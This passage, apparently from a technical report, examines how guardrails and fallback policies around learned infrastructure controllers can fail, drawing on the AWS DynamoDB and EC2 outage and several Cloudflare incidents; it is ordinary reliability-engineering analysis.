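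2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans. Another Enactor took the latest and quickly applied it to every entry.
3. The fast Enactor then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
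5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This removed every address from the entry, so programs could no longer find DynamoDB.
6. The missing plan left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another one, and people had to repair it by hand.

Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the directory as the source of the problem, which alone would use up a month's error budget for a 99.9% target. Customers could not make new connections to DynamoDB in the region for almost three hours.

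Applying only newer plans and deleting very old ones are sensible rules. They failed because the system did not check again that the plan was newer when it wrote each entry, and the clean-up did not confirm that a plan was out of use before deleting it. A guardrail around a learned controller can have the same flaw. In the earlier autoscaler example, a floor of 34 replicas was right for 3,000 requests a second. If a delayed order to cut to 34 takes effect when load has reached 4,000, the floor should be 45, but the order has already passed the check.

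The outage continued after DynamoDB recovered. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, keeps a temporary lease on each physical machine it manages, and it needs DynamoDB to renew those leases. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB returned, EC2 tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits Huang and colleagues' definition of a metastable failure. Engineers had no established procedure for it, but they eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the management servers. EC2 renewed the last leases three hours after DynamoDB had recovered.

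A guardrail then caused further harm. AWS's network load balancers regularly test the machines behind them and stop sending traffic to any that fail. Because of the backlog, new servers went into service before their network settings had reached them. These servers alternately failed and passed the tests, so the system kept removing and restoring them. This overloaded the testing system, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took whole groups of working machines out of service. The connection errors stopped after engineers disabled the automatic failover.

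AWS planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when these tests fail, which would put a rate limit on a guardrail. It also planned new tests of EC2's lease recovery.

### Faults in the guardrails themselves

A guardrail cannot correct a model's mistake if both rely on the same faulty measurement. Judoscale's *Post-mortem* describes an ordinary autoscaler that added no servers for 12 hours because it used its newest measurement to decide which period to examine, and one measurement was dated far in the future. A check that only rejected measurements more than 30 seconds old might have missed this error. If a learned autoscaler and its fallback both chose the period this way, neither would respond to a rise in load. A timestamp check should therefore reject future dates as well as old ones, and a latency monitor is more useful if it gets its data by a different route.

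Monitors can also check for the wrong kind of failure. During the October outage, AWS's customer-support site could bypass its account system if that system failed to respond. But the system returned invalid responses, so the site didn't bypass it and locked out legitimate customers. Similarly, an autoscaler that switches to its fallback only when the model returns nothing would accept a wrong value that arrives on time.

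Sometimes a check works but the response to it is harmful. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a website visitor is a person or a bot. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* explains that the model used about 60 features, which it read from a list that the company's software limited to 200. A change to database permissions filled the list with duplicates and pushed it over the limit. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed, and websites returned errors for about three hours. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots turned away real people.

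By May 2026, Cloudflare had changed its systems to keep using the last good configuration when they cannot read a new one. If no earlier configuration is available, they let traffic through without the check where reduced service is better than none. Reusing the last good configuration resembles the database feature that returns to a query plan that worked before, and it adds little or no load.

Recording a failure also takes resources. In the November outage, Cloudflare's error-reporting tools used so much processor time that they slowed responses. Huang and colleagues describe two incidents at Spotify in 2013. After the first, engineers added detailed logging to learn more about failed requests. During the second, that logging made each retry use more resources and worsened the overload. A guardrail that records the inputs to every bad decision should therefore limit how much it writes.

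Correct guardrails can also conflict and make the system oscillate, a problem that Saxena and colleagues left open. Suppose the service with 3,000 requests a second has a latency rule that sets the count to 40 replicas when p99 exceeds 250 ms, and a spending rule that removes 10% when there are more than 38 replicas. At 40 replicas, the spending rule cuts the count to 36. At 36, p99 rises to 276 ms, and the latency rule sets the count back to 40. Either 37 or 38 replicas would satisfy both rules, but neither rule produces those counts. Hysteresis would slow the cycle but not end it. A single program that applies both limits could set the count to 37 directly, and engineers could decide in advance which limit takes priority when no count satisfies both.

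Users may also trigger a guardrail deliberately. On a shared system, someone could create unusual activity to make an uncertainty gate switch everyone to a slower policy. Saxena and colleagues warned that such activity could also make the system keep retraining its model. An operator could limit how much one customer's activity counts toward a trigger, set a minimum time between retraining runs, and apply the fallback only to the customer whose activity looks unusual.

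Limiting a guardrail's scope also reduces the damage from accidental triggers. Brooker's *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* discusses circuit breakers, which stop sending requests to a service after too many failures. If a database is split into three parts and one is overloaded, a circuit breaker may block requests to all three and turn a partial failure into a complete one. A guardrail that disables a model across a whole fleet because it performs badly for one service has the same fault. But measuring each service separately leaves less data for each decision, so false alarms become more likely or detection becomes slower.

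### When the fallback is the old production policy

Most of the fallbacks in earlier sections are policies that ran the service, or services like it, before the learned controller did. This answers some of Gabrielson's objections. Amazon's database had never been able to handle the website's full traffic, whereas an old autoscaler may have managed the whole service for years. Operators can also reasonably keep an old policy just for emergencies, because it may waste servers on a normal day but still be more dependable under unfamiliar load. Saxena and colleagues add that many operating-system policies need little history, so they can often start making decisions immediately.

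This advantage fades as traffic grows, new software needs more memory, and engineers stop adjusting the old rule's thresholds. A model that keeps fewer spare servers also leaves the fallback less room for error. The old rule may have been safe at 60% utilization but take over at 90%, outside the recoverable region. *The 3 AM Call* (2026), published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes a traffic spike that an ordinary reactive autoscaler detected within five minutes. The new machines took another 40 minutes to start, and by then the spike was over. When a model forecasts load, operators may not notice this weakness until the fallback has to run without it.

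The old policy may also need capacity that other systems need at the same time. Surfing Complexity's *Thoughts on the Buildkite Aug 25 incident* (2026) discusses an autoscaler that could not promptly add background workers because a software deployment had just used up the cluster's spare capacity. A faulty model update could cause a much larger shortage. If 1,000 services each switched to the old policy and went from 34 replicas to 40, they would request 6,000 more replicas at once. During the October outage, customers could not start new EC2 servers for hours, so a fallback that depended on new servers would have had no effect. Operators can reduce this risk by updating models on a few services at a time and by reserving some capacity for the fallback. Brooker warns that such reserves are tempting to cut because they are seldom used.

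Even if the old policy still works well, the switch back to it may be untested. Cloudflare had an off switch for misbehaving security rules and had used it successfully several times. On December 5, 2025, engineers used it for the first time on one type of rule. According to *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*, this exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The change reached the whole network within seconds and affected customers accounting for 28% of the company's web traffic for about 25 minutes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly supports off switches but notes that every reliability feature adds complexity and new ways to fail.

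Rehearsing the fallback is the most direct remedy. Cloudflare held a drill with more than 200 staff in April 2026 to practice its emergency procedures. For a learned controller, an operator could let the old policy run each service for half an hour a day, staggered so that only a few services switch at a time. If the old policy needs 20% more servers, this raises the average server count by only about 0.4%. It tests the switch in both directions and shows whether the old policy can still manage the service. It would also provide a recent baseline for judging whether the model is doing better. Because a rehearsal at normal load cannot show what happens when every service switches together, operators also need to test simultaneous switches in a simulation or a separate cluster.

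Rehearsals and other safety work have their own risks. Cloudflare had an outage on February 20, 2026, after it automated a manual task as part of a program meant to prevent outages.

### Public reports about learned controllers

Web and news searches in December 2026 found no public incident report that blamed an outage on a decision by a learned infrastructure controller. The closest case was Cloudflare's outage in November 2025, which the company later said was triggered by a failed rollout of its machine-learning classifier. The rollout failed because the model's input file was too large, not because the model made a bad decision. The case also differs because the model classifies visitors rather than allocating servers or other resources.

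News coverage does not change this count. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Kitson (2026), in *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*, covers a series of breakdowns in November that led to speculation about uncontrolled AI. The "AI-driven fixes" in the headline could mean software changes made with AI rather than bad decisions by a learned controller. Outages can also cluster by chance. According to a calculation in Surfing Complexity, if 12 accidents happened at random times in a year, the chance of exactly one in each month would be about 1 in 18,600.

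Finding no reports is weak evidence that learned controllers rarely fail. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting Learnings from Outages (Real-World Engineering Challenges #10)* notes that most outages at most technology companies never lead to a public report. Todd Underwood, a director at Google, changed the details of a real machine-learning outage in his talk *Nothing to Recommend It* (2021) to keep those involved anonymous. A report may also mention a shortage of servers without saying that a model set the number. Many failures are too small to need a report, such as a slight rise in slow requests that uses up a month's error budget without taking the service down.
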